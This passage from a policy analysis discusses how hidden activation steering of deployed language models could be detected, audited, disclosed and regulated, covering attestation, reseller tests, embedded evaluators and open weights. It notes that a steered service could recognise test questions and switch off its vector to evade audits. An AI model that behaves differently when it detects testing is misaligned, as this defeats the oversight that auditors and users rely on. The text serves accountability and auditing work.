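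The attack model in *TensorCommitments* (2026) comes closest to steering. It includes activation tampering and code injection into the serving software, but the paper's numerical example adds a disturbance to the weights.

Hardware can also provide proof. A secure processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. This would reveal new steering code, but if the approved software already supported steering, the operator could load a steering vector as ordinary data. The signed hash would have to cover that data too.

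Customers of a closed model have fewer options, because they have no trusted copy to compare it with. *From Models to Services* notes that statistical tests can then compare a service only with its own past answers. Such tests could reveal a vector added after release, but not one present at release. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares single-token answers from a reseller with those from a deployment the customer trusts, such as the developer's own API. This could expose steering by a reseller, but not by the developer, because the reference would then have the same vector. The paper also considers providers that recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model. A steered service could similarly switch off its vector when it recognises a test.

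### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outside auditors can look for odd behaviour without knowing its cause, but AuditBench's agent found hidden quirks in fewer than 60% of runs even with its best tool. An auditor who can inspect the serving code and ask staff what changes the activations has a much better chance of finding steering.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators this kind of access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they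 assess.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had started working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may publicly object to these redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

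OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found new vulnerabilities.

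The METR team at Anthropic would be well placed to find a vector that weakens refusals, because its access extends to training and safeguards. But the team's six people can't review every change to a large service. They also have no access to customer data, so they can't count how often a topic comes up in real conversations. Anthropic also generally withholds details of its models' architecture, which might include where a program adds a vector. Because the team's job is to assess risk, it has little reason to look for harmless fixations, such as a model that keeps mentioning a bridge.

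### Open weights

With open weights, anyone can add a vector while the model runs, or save it into the model file and share the result under a new name, and the original developer may never find out. Under the AI Act, the person who made the change would normally fall below the threshold for becoming a provider. The Act also exempts many open models from the documentation duties, unless they have systemic risk. To qualify, the developer must use a licence that lets anyone modify the model, so a developer that forbids steering in general would lose the exemption.

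Technical checks work better for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone can compare a shared file with the original weights, or rerun a hosting company's prompts on those weights and compare the answers. The answers will match only if the host also used the same prompt and number format, and a mismatch doesn't show whether a change was harmful or undisclosed.

### Steering as a safeguard

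A ban on steering deployed models would also rule out useful safeguards, such as capping activations to keep a model close to its normal persona, or conditional steering that makes it refuse harmful requests. A company could add or remove such a safeguard quickly, without retraining. Researchers also need steering to find out what features do and to study how models behave when they don't recognise that they are being tested. Rules for deployed models can exempt these experiments as long as the public isn't using the steered model.

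No major provider appears to say that it steers its public chat model today. Anthropic openly offered a steered model, Golden Gate Claude, but only for 24 hours. Neuronpedia and Goodfire also offer steering, but their users choose it. The lack of statements from major providers is weak evidence that they don't steer, because no current rule clearly requires them to disclose steering.

### How much to disclose

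The case for disclosing every change to a model's behaviour is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes will matter. Anthropic's steering of bias features and OpenAI's reward for a nerdy personality both had unintended effects. Disclosure could take little effort, because a program could publish the date and a new hash each time the configuration changed, without exposing trade secrets or the details of a safeguard. Someone who noticed odd behaviour could then check whether anything had changed that day. But a busy service could produce so many notices that nobody would read them, and nobody could tell from a hash what a change does.

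The Commission prefers to reserve duties for significant changes, so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. People would also be more likely to read notices if companies issued fewer of them. This approach is reasonable for small amounts of fine-tuning, but computing power is a poor measure of significance for steering, which uses almost none whatever its effect. A measure based on behaviour would work better. A provider could run several thousand unrelated prompts before and after each change, and disclose the change if topics, refusals or style shifted by more than a set amount. This test would easily catch a strong fixation, but it could miss a rare tic or a quirk with an unusual trigger.

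A regulator could instead hold companies responsible for outcomes, whatever method caused them. A user who asks about baseball and gets a conspiracy theory is equally badly served whether the cause is a prompt, training or steering. Rules that name particular methods also encourage companies to switch to others. SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents already applies to outcomes, but only for the most serious harms. Someone has to notice lesser harms first, and a slight preference for one brand could go unnoticed for months. Investigators would then need to know what had changed and when, so companies would have to keep complete internal logs even if they never had to publish a change.
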